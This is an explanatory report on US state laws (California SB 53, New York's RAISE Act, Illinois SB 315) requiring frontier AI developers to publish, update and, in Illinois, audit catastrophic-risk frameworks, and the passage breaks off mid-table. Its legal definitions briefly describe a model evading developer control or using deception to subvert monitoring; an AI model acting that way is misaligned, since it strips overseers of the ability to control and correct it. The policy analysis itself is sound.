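# State AI Audit Laws in the United States: Published, Updated and Externally Verified Governance Frameworks for Frontier Developers

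## Which states regulate frontier AI developers, and what do the main terms mean?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. All three states require the largest of these companies to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe. All three also require developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the state. Only Illinois requires each of the largest companies to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether it has complied with the law. California has separately enacted two statutes on who may audit AI.

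California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI developers under similar laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the law closer to California's, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Long passages are identical in all three laws, so one explanation of the main terms covers them all.

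### Who the laws cover

These laws define a foundation model as an AI model, such as those behind today's chatbots, that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. It becomes a frontier model once its developer has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its original training. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

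A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The revenue need not come from AI, so a small laboratory counts as large if its corporate group earned enough. A company with a very capable model but few customers may fall below the threshold, and it would not count as large at least until the year after its revenue exceeds $500 million.

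Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties, most importantly the framework. Other frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report when they release a model, report critical safety incidents, and refrain from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a slightly narrower scope. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

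Both thresholds are proxies for what legislators care about. Computing power measures the effort that went into a model, not how dangerous it is, and the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt a change. The department must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who falls under the law. At present they mostly cannot, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used and others have to estimate it.

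### What counts as catastrophic risk

The three states share one definition. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to a very large harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

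- gives expert-level help to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. In all three states, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

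The definition is narrower than the phrase "catastrophic risk" suggests. The harm must come from a single incident, so ten thousand separate thefts of $200,000 each, totaling $2 billion, would not count on a natural reading. The cyberattack clause covers only attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human supervision. If a skilled criminal directs the model step by step and brings down a power grid, the definition does not obviously apply, because its clause on expert-level help concerns weapons, not hacking.

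On control, by contrast, the New York definition is broader than Wiley Rein's summary of it. The definition covers a model that evades control, whether or not it does so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The summary includes that condition, but the statute attaches it to a different term, the critical safety incident, an event that a developer must report to the state.

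There are four such events, and three of them require actual harm. The first occurs when someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and death or bodily injury results. Theft of weights that injures nobody does not count by itself. The second occurs when a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, and the third when a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt. The fourth does not require harm. It occurs when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

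### Four things that people call an audit

Writers on these laws use "audit" for at least four activities, which causes much confusion. Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to test, before any release, whether the model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. If the model scores above a certain level, the framework requires the company to add filters and a named executive to sign off.

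An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and either the company's own staff or an outside laboratory can run it. In a risk assessment, the company uses the score and whatever else it knows to judge how dangerous it would be to release the model. A compliance auditor later checks whether staff ran the test before the release, whether they added filters if the score required them, and whether the executive signed off.

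Even if the honest answer to all three questions is yes, the company may have chosen the wrong level, or a determined person may still be able to get past the filters. Judging whether the safeguards are good enough requires a standard of safety that does not come from the company's own document.

All three state laws require large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and to publish summaries of their assessments. The requirements for outside evaluation are weaker. A developer must explain its approach to using third parties and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, but one that used none could apparently meet the disclosure duty by saying so.

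Illinois is the only state that requires a compliance audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines the company's compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, but need not test a model or decide whether it is safe. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the duty as "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models", which could wrongly suggest that the auditor must do both.

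No state requires an outsider to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. New York may come closest in practice. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review companies' frameworks. The RAISE Act does not, however, require developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

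### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning for letting companies write the rules that others will check them against comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding AI safety bill. The report took no position on any particular bill but offered principles, summed up as "trust but verify".

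Bommasani and colleagues argue that the science of evaluating AI models is immature and that developers hold much of the existing expertise. The public cannot rely on developers' word alone, they say, because the industry has no settled norms of transparency and remains opaque in important areas. They therefore want governments to require publication under clear standards that policymakers set, and to build on the industry's expertise while creating robust ways for independent parties to verify its safety claims. In their reading, this combination worked better for consumer products and energy than relying on companies alone. They also call for whistleblower protections, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful events.

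Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, restate the case with a year of experience behind them. Policymakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, and policymakers who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies disclose their practices, and the evidence for them, produces the information that a better law would need. (One member of the writing group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the 2025 study. He has since joined Anthropic, one of the developers that must register in New York.)

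According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's SB 53 adopts key elements of the study. The legislature's findings repeat some of the study's principles almost verbatim. The 2025 study names three instruments for increasing transparency, which are whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing, but the corresponding finding in SB 53 omits third-party evaluations. If the Assembly's analysis is right, SB 53 also does not meet the study's call for clear standards.

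So California's law relies more on trust than on verification. State officials receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, employees may report concerns, and the attorney general can sue. But the law doesn't require anyone independent to regularly check a company's records against its promises. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

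If the state holds a company to its own promises, the company has a reason to promise little and to be vague. Defenders of this approach can reply that publication lets customers, researchers and legislators compare frameworks and criticise the weak ones. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the published framework describes what the company does. The Illinois audit is the first state mandate meant specifically to check whether it does.

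### What is in force in December 2026

SB 53 is the only one of the three frontier developer laws in force. The RAISE Act and the Illinois Act take effect on 1 January 2027, and no state yet requires a compliance audit.

| Law | Date in force | Framework duty | Audit duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | 1 January 2026 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | None | Attorney general |
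| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025, amended March 2026) | 1 January 2027 | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | None | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services for registration |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | 1 January 2027, with two later start dates | Yes, from 1 January 2028 | Annual compliance audit from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency for registration |
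| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (September 2026) | Ordinarily 1 January 2027 | None | None; they concern who may act as an auditor | See the section on auditors |

The entry for SB 813 and AB 1405 follows California's rule that a statute enacted in September normally takes effect on the following 1 January, unless it is an urgency measure or sets its own date.

According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York has already opened its registration portal, large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

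The Illinois dates need more care, because law firms describe them differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has "many substantive compliance obligations" beginning in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* refers to "certain obligations", the audit among them. (The firms cannot agree on the day of signature either: Greenberg Traurig and Morrison Foerster give 6 July, Latham & Watkins 7 July.)

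The text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted bears out the more modest description. Exactly two duties on developers carry a 2028 date: to publish and follow a framework, and to hire an auditor. The annual review of the framework has no date of its own, but it can hardly begin before the framework does. The disclosure statement, a filing that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, is due from 1 January 2027. The remaining duties have no separate date and so begin with the Act itself, also on 1 January 2027. They include:

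- transparency reports for new or substantially modified models;
- regular summaries, for the state, of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours;
- the ban on materially false statements;
- the protections for whistleblowers.

The 90-day rule in the table applies to the audit, not the framework. If a developer first qualifies as large on 1 January 2029 because of its 2028 revenue, it must have a framework immediately, but its audit duty begins on 1 April.

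The staggered start also means that in 2027 a large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have one. This will hardly matter for most companies, since California already requires a framework and New York soon will. A court could read the law either way on whether Illinois can penalise a company in 2027 for breaching a framework it published to satisfy California. The duty to comply begins only in 2028, but the penalty section has no delayed start and covers any large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework".

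## What must a published governance framework contain?

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, which are worded almost identically in the California, New York and Illinois laws. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act instead required a "safety and security protocol" that specified protections against "critical harm" and detailed the developer's testing procedures. The 2026 amendment replaced that protocol with a framework modeled on California's.

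The laws specify the topics a framework must cover but leave nearly all of the content to the developer. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a twenty-page document from May 2026, is both the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes OpenAI's document as a voluntary structure designed expressly to match the laws of all three states, and notes that OpenAI released it on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. "Voluntary" is wrong, because California requires OpenAI to have a framework. The timing gives some support to the claim that the document was designed to match all three states' laws, but the claim is doubtful because OpenAI names only California's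 law and the European rules, though it writes that it aims to meet "various frontier AI laws".

OpenAI also keeps an older document, the Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that it covers practices beyond what the law requires. The text of SB 53 does not settle whether a stricter promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is binding. Arguably it is not, because California requires a developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has given that label to the newer document. But the statute's definition arguably includes any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them.

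### The ten topics

**Standards.** A developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The laws do not specify any particular standard. OpenAI writes that its approach is "informed by" ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and by the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nobody can check that claim, because almost any approach could be described that way. The company is more definite about information security, where it cites ISO 27001 certification, which can be checked.

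The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses how many thresholds to set, where to set them and how to measure them. OpenAI, for example, has three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected laboratory equipment to produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

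Those descriptions are specific enough to dispute, but OpenAI does not publish which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or what scores count. It mentions performance levels set in advance without disclosing them, and leaves the final decision to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is cautious, but it does not promise to do so again.

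The laws also let a developer choose which risks to concentrate on. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI principally builds safeguards against biological and chemical ones. It explains that nuclear weapons need classified knowledge and scarce material, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. This may well be sensible, and it describes an approach, as California requires.

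**Mitigations.** A developer must describe how it applies safeguards in response to its assessments. The laws do not specify which safeguards each level of danger requires. OpenAI's firmest promise is that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, it will not deploy the model without further measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. But OpenAI does not define "acceptable" or tie its tiers to particular safeguards.

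**Review before release or extensive internal use.** The developer must explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so giving an outside tester access does not count. The laws do not define extensive internal use, so a company whose engineers have worked with an unreleased model every day for months has to judge for itself whether that use is extensive.

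The laws also do not say who must carry out the review, or whether that person can stop a release. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail, which creates a useful record. But the company writes only that a model "may be approved", without saying who approves it, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more about deployment decisions.

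The framework must cover the developer's use of **third parties** to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. The developer decides whom to use, for what and how often. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and that this "may include" independent evaluators. This wording seems hard to breach because it only describes what OpenAI may do.

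**Updating.** A developer must describe how it revisits the framework and what triggers a change. It must also explain how it decides that it has modified a model substantially enough to require a new public transparency report, so each company in effect sets its own threshold. OpenAI gives several reasons for updating its European model reports, such as a material change in capabilities after further training, but does not expressly define a substantial modification for California's purposes.

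**Security of model weights.** The framework must cover the practices that protect unreleased weights from tampering or theft by outsiders or the company's own staff. The laws do not say how capable a thief the developer must be able to stop, and a defence that stops a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI is most specific on this topic, listing encryption of stored and transmitted weights, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logging. An auditor could ask to see each of these. But a few lines later, OpenAI says only that it "may" monitor and log grants of access to interfaces to the weights.

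**Incidents.** The developer must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The laws set reporting deadlines in a separate section but let the developer decide how to detect and respond to incidents. OpenAI keeps its procedures in a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan and summarises them in its framework. The summary lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as possible sources of reports. It also mentions that the plan contains a method for judging severity, but the framework does not include that method.

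**Internal governance.** A developer must describe the governance practices that ensure it carries out the rest of the framework. It need not have a risk officer or a board committee, or separate the people who sell a model from those who clear it for release. OpenAI assigns responsibility for complying with California's law to a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and does not name an officer. This could cause difficulty in Illinois, where the General Assembly's text requires the auditor to assess how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for implementation, although the framework itself need not identify them.

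**Risk from internal use.** Finally, the developer must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its processes to models it has released, "and in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms", but does not specify which cases.

The limitation also appears to leave out some catastrophic risks from internal use. For example, an employee could use an unreleased model to make a pathogen without the model circumventing anything. Elsewhere in the document OpenAI mentions approving models for internal use "where applicable", so its practice may be broader than this sentence suggests, but a reader cannot tell from the document.

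### "Approaches" and "in detail"

California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. Under S8828, the amending bill as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it in January, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* covers the same bill, which does bring New York's law closer to California's but still requires more on this point.

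A company can describe its approach to outside testing without describing anything it does. For example, a company that had never hired an outside tester could truthfully write that it takes a risk-based approach and involves experts where appropriate. "Handles" refers to what the company does, and "in detail" calls for enough information that an outsider could recognise the practice on seeing it.

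Someone checking compliance must determine whether the document contains what the law requires, and then whether the company did what it wrote. In California, almost any relevant sentence passes the first check, but if the sentence is vague, there is little to compare the company's conduct against in the second. In New York, a reviewer can object to the document itself before looking at internal records. OpenAI's sentence on external experts would be hard to defend there as a detailed description.

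How much detail is enough remains uncertain. S8828 does not define the required level of detail, and the duty begins only on 1 January 2027. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could clarify this through rules to implement the Act. It may also consider requiring companies to publish more information or send it their frameworks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California makes as it begins to implement SB 53.

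Illinois requires an auditor, but the framework need only describe the developer's approach. New York requires a more detailed framework and no audit. A developer will probably publish one framework for the whole country. If it writes that framework to New York's standard, the Illinois auditor will have something definite to check, because Illinois also requires the company to comply with its framework. If it writes to California's standard, the auditor will have only vague commitments to check.

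### What a developer may redact

All three laws let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

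A company can have good reason to withhold details from its published framework. For example, if it tests whether its models can explain how to culture a dangerous virus, it should not have to publish the questions and answers.

SB 53 limits redactions to what is "necessary", but the developer first decides what qualifies, and the law does not require anyone outside the company to see the full text. Illinois will have stronger outside review once audits begin in 2028, because the auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the state's Act. New York could adopt a rule asking for frameworks, though S8828 does not specify whether the state would receive them unredacted.

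A company can also avoid the redaction rules by leaving details out. The rules cover information that a developer puts into a document and then hides, not a passing score that exists only in an internal manual. When a company redacts information, it has to preserve what it hid, and readers learn that something is there and roughly why it is hidden. None of this applies when the company omits the information. OpenAI, for example, mentions that it has undisclosed performance levels but does not mark them as redacted. Omission is the easier course under the "approaches" wording, though New York's "in detail" wording should make it harder.

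### How published frameworks score

OpenAI is not unusual in this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies. They drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in AI and in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation and their reasoning.

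Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, was 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
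| Governance | 20% | 75% |

These scores do not measure legal compliance, because several criteria go well beyond the statutes. One criterion is that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, in terms of probability and severity, which no state requires. A framework could score 8% and still satisfy California's law. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that AI risk management is young and that scoring involves judgement. They assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it.

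The gap between the median score and that of an imaginary best company is more informative than the low totals. Even the imaginary best company scores only 39% on risk analysis, which fits the view that nobody yet knows how to do this part well. On governance it scores 75%, while the median is 20%, although a company can appoint a risk officer without any scientific advance. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

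The study also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words that nobody could measure, such as "severe" or "acceptable". Several companies judged their own risks relative to those of competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal planning tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

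OpenAI published its new framework about five months later, with a statute in view, and much of the same language is still there.

Other graders have looked at frameworks less closely. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six domains, and AI Lab Watch both rate a company's safety practices as a whole. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric with seven criteria and grades from A to F, but did not apply it.

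### A vague commitment and a testable one

The company and both commitments in this example are invented. Northfield AI wants to include in its framework a promise to test each model for help with biological weapons before release. Its first draft reads:

> Before releasing a frontier model, we evaluate as appropriate whether it could meaningfully assist in creating biological weapons, and we apply suitable safeguards.

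Its second draft reads:

> Before we give the public or any customer access to a frontier model, our biosecurity team runs the Pathogen Troubleshooting Test, version 3 (200 questions), on the final model with its safeguards switched off. If the model answers 120 or more questions correctly, we do not release it until its filters block at least 990 of 1,000 prohibited requests in a second test. The chief risk officer signs the decision to release. We keep the test, the model's answers, both scores and the signed decision for five years.

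Suppose the model answers 126 questions correctly, its filters block 970 of the 1,000 requests, and Northfield releases it anyway. Under the second draft, the company has broken its framework, and anyone with the two scores and the release date can see that. Under the first, Northfield can reply, perhaps sincerely, that it evaluated the model as far as was appropriate and that filters that stop 97% of bad requests are suitable. Nobody could prove it wrong, because the first draft sets no standard that the model could fail.

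An auditor would still need evidence that the scores are genuine. A testable commitment can also be a bad one. The right mark might be 80, or the questions might miss the step that stops amateurs from making a weapon. Northfield could set its mark at 199 and pass nearly every model it builds, but it would have to publish that mark, and a biologist could read it and object. Northfield could redact the questions to protect public safety and still publish the second draft in full.

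### Should the wording be loose?

The case for loose wording starts from how little anyone knows. A company might name a test that looks demanding this year and find that every new model passes or fails it the next, making the results uninformative. If the company remains bound to that test, staff will spend time on it while the danger moves elsewhere. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn against locking in rules too early for the same reason. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and it would be odd to demand an exact passing score for something the company is still learning to measure. Even Stelling and colleagues allow that discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty.

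This is a good argument against writing tests into a statute, but a much weaker one against a company writing them into its own framework, which it can revise at any time as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that is unsure which biological test is best can still state exactly who signs a release, whether the test comes before or after it, and which records the company keeps.

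Companies also have a self-interested reason to be vague, because a state can penalise them for breaking their own promises. Of the rules on what a framework must contain, New York's "in detail" requirement most clearly counters that incentive.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, objects more broadly to developer-written frameworks, arguing that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. Precise wording would not solve this problem. Northfield could still raise its mark from 120 to 180 next spring, although the change would be easy to see.

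California Governor Gavin Newsom now appears to share some of this concern. On 18 November 2026, less than fourteen months after SB 53 became law, he released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving this to the companies. Companies would also have to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals, so developers still decide what to promise in their frameworks. If California does set the standards, it will have to choose the tests and replace them as quickly as new models make them useless.

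## How often must the framework be updated, and may a developer weaken it?

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". Within 30 days of making a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification. It may weaken the framework at any time if it follows these steps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard. That is accurate for updates, because the three laws word their update requirements almost identically.

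### Yearly review and the 30-day rule

The laws do not specify who conducts the yearly review, what it must consider or whether the company must keep a record of it. A developer that reviews its framework and changes nothing need not tell anyone, so outsiders cannot distinguish a careful review from no review. In California, a company whose framework dates from 1 January 2026, when the duty began, should finish its first review by about 1 January 2027. Illinois will have a stronger check from 2028, because the auditor must examine the yearly review, among other duties.

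The 30-day rule applies only to a "material modification", which SB 53 does not define (DLA Piper, 2025). New York and Illinois do not define it either. A change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, shows why the missing definition matters. Until May 2025, one of the policy's security standards excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop. Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" in its online change log.

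SB 53 was not yet law, so the 30-day rule did not apply. But the state laws require a framework to cover theft of model weights by insiders, and an attorney general could reasonably call the same change material today. The developer first decides whether a change is material, and a court would review that decision only if the state sued.

The 30 days also start at the modification, so a company can apparently work under a new rule for a month before publishing it.

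Developers do not need state approval to revise their frameworks, and no state sets a minimum standard that a revised framework must meet. New York nearly set one in the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, which prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could not have avoided this prohibition by rewriting its framework. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor's amendments removed the prohibition.

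A revised framework must still cover all ten topics, and if the old version required the board to approve changes, the board must approve the revision. The ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers the justification for the change, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it cites new scientific evidence when its real reason is a launch date, but not if it admits that it wants to keep up with its competitors.

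The penalties may even encourage developers to weaken their frameworks. National Law Review (2026) identifies a gap between a company's practices and its published commitments as a source of liability in Illinois. A company can close that gap by improving its practices or by lowering its commitments. Lowering them does not excuse an earlier breach, but it prevents the next one and will often cost less than improving practices.

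### What developers must disclose between reviews

The transparency report due at each deployment gives basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under its framework. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format.

A developer that weakens its framework can also disclose less in these reports. It has to summarise the assessments it conducted under the framework, so if it drops a test, it need not mention that test in the next report. The laws also do not require the report to identify which version of the framework the developer applied.

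Staff may use a model for months before its transparency report comes out, so large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), a developer needs the state AI office's agreement to use a different schedule. The Illinois wording is ambiguous about whether the state must agree to the schedule or only to later updates, though Latham & Watkins read it as meaning the schedule.

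All three states exempt these summaries from their public records laws, so the public does not see them. The summaries also cover only assessments the company has made. A developer that assessed nothing during a quarter could argue that it has nothing to send, although it might then be breaking its own framework.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing a major safety commitment while SB 53 was in force. The earlier version tied capability levels to required safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The commitment did not depend on what other companies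 did.

Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers of models that could greatly accelerate AI research protect them roughly to Security Level 4, a demanding grade defined by the research organisation RAND. For its own such models, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and test its safeguards more thoroughly. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", but promises to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

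Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

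The new policy added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models, and the company aims to have independent outsiders review them. In April, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, request such a review and approve the reviewers.

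Observers disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. GovAI stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless. Both points can be true, because Anthropic's safeguards may have been just as strong the day after the change, but the old commitment covered what the company would do when its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which gives an auditor nothing to check.

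### What the update rules would require of that change

The update rules may not have applied to the change. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and says it handles SB 53's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". If the pledge to pause appeared only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic can argue that it did not modify its statutory framework. But SB 53's definition may cover the policy whatever Anthropic calls it, as it may with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

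If the rules applied, Anthropic had until 26 March 2026 to publish the new policy and a justification, because removing a commitment to stop development is a material modification on any sensible reading. It published both on 24 February, so it would have complied fully. California could not have objected that the justification was weak or that the public was less safe.

The 30-day rule would therefore have made little difference here, because Anthropic already explains its revisions publicly. It is more useful against a company that would rather delete a commitment quietly.

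Anthropic's reasoning also supports a minimum standard. If stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, a law that binds all of them could remove that problem in a way that a duty to publish explanations cannot. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

### A framework revised in the middle of an audit year

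Northfield AI, the invented company from the previous section, does not release a model that scores 120 or more on its pathogen test until the model's filters block at least 990 of 1,000 prohibited requests. Suppose that in June 2028 it raises the threshold from 120 to 150, so that fewer models need filters this strong.

| Date in 2028 | Event | Which version governs the release? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Version 1 is in force, with a mark of 120 | |
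| 10 March | Northfield releases Model A, which scored 126; its filters block 992 requests | Version 1; Northfield complied |
| 12 June | The chief risk officer approves version 2, with a mark of 150, effective at once | |
| 20 June | Northfield releases Model B, which scored 135; its filters block 960 requests | Disputed |
| 10 July | Northfield publishes version 2 and its justification | |
| 5 September | Northfield releases Model C, which scored 140; its filters block 960 requests | Version 2; Northfield complied |

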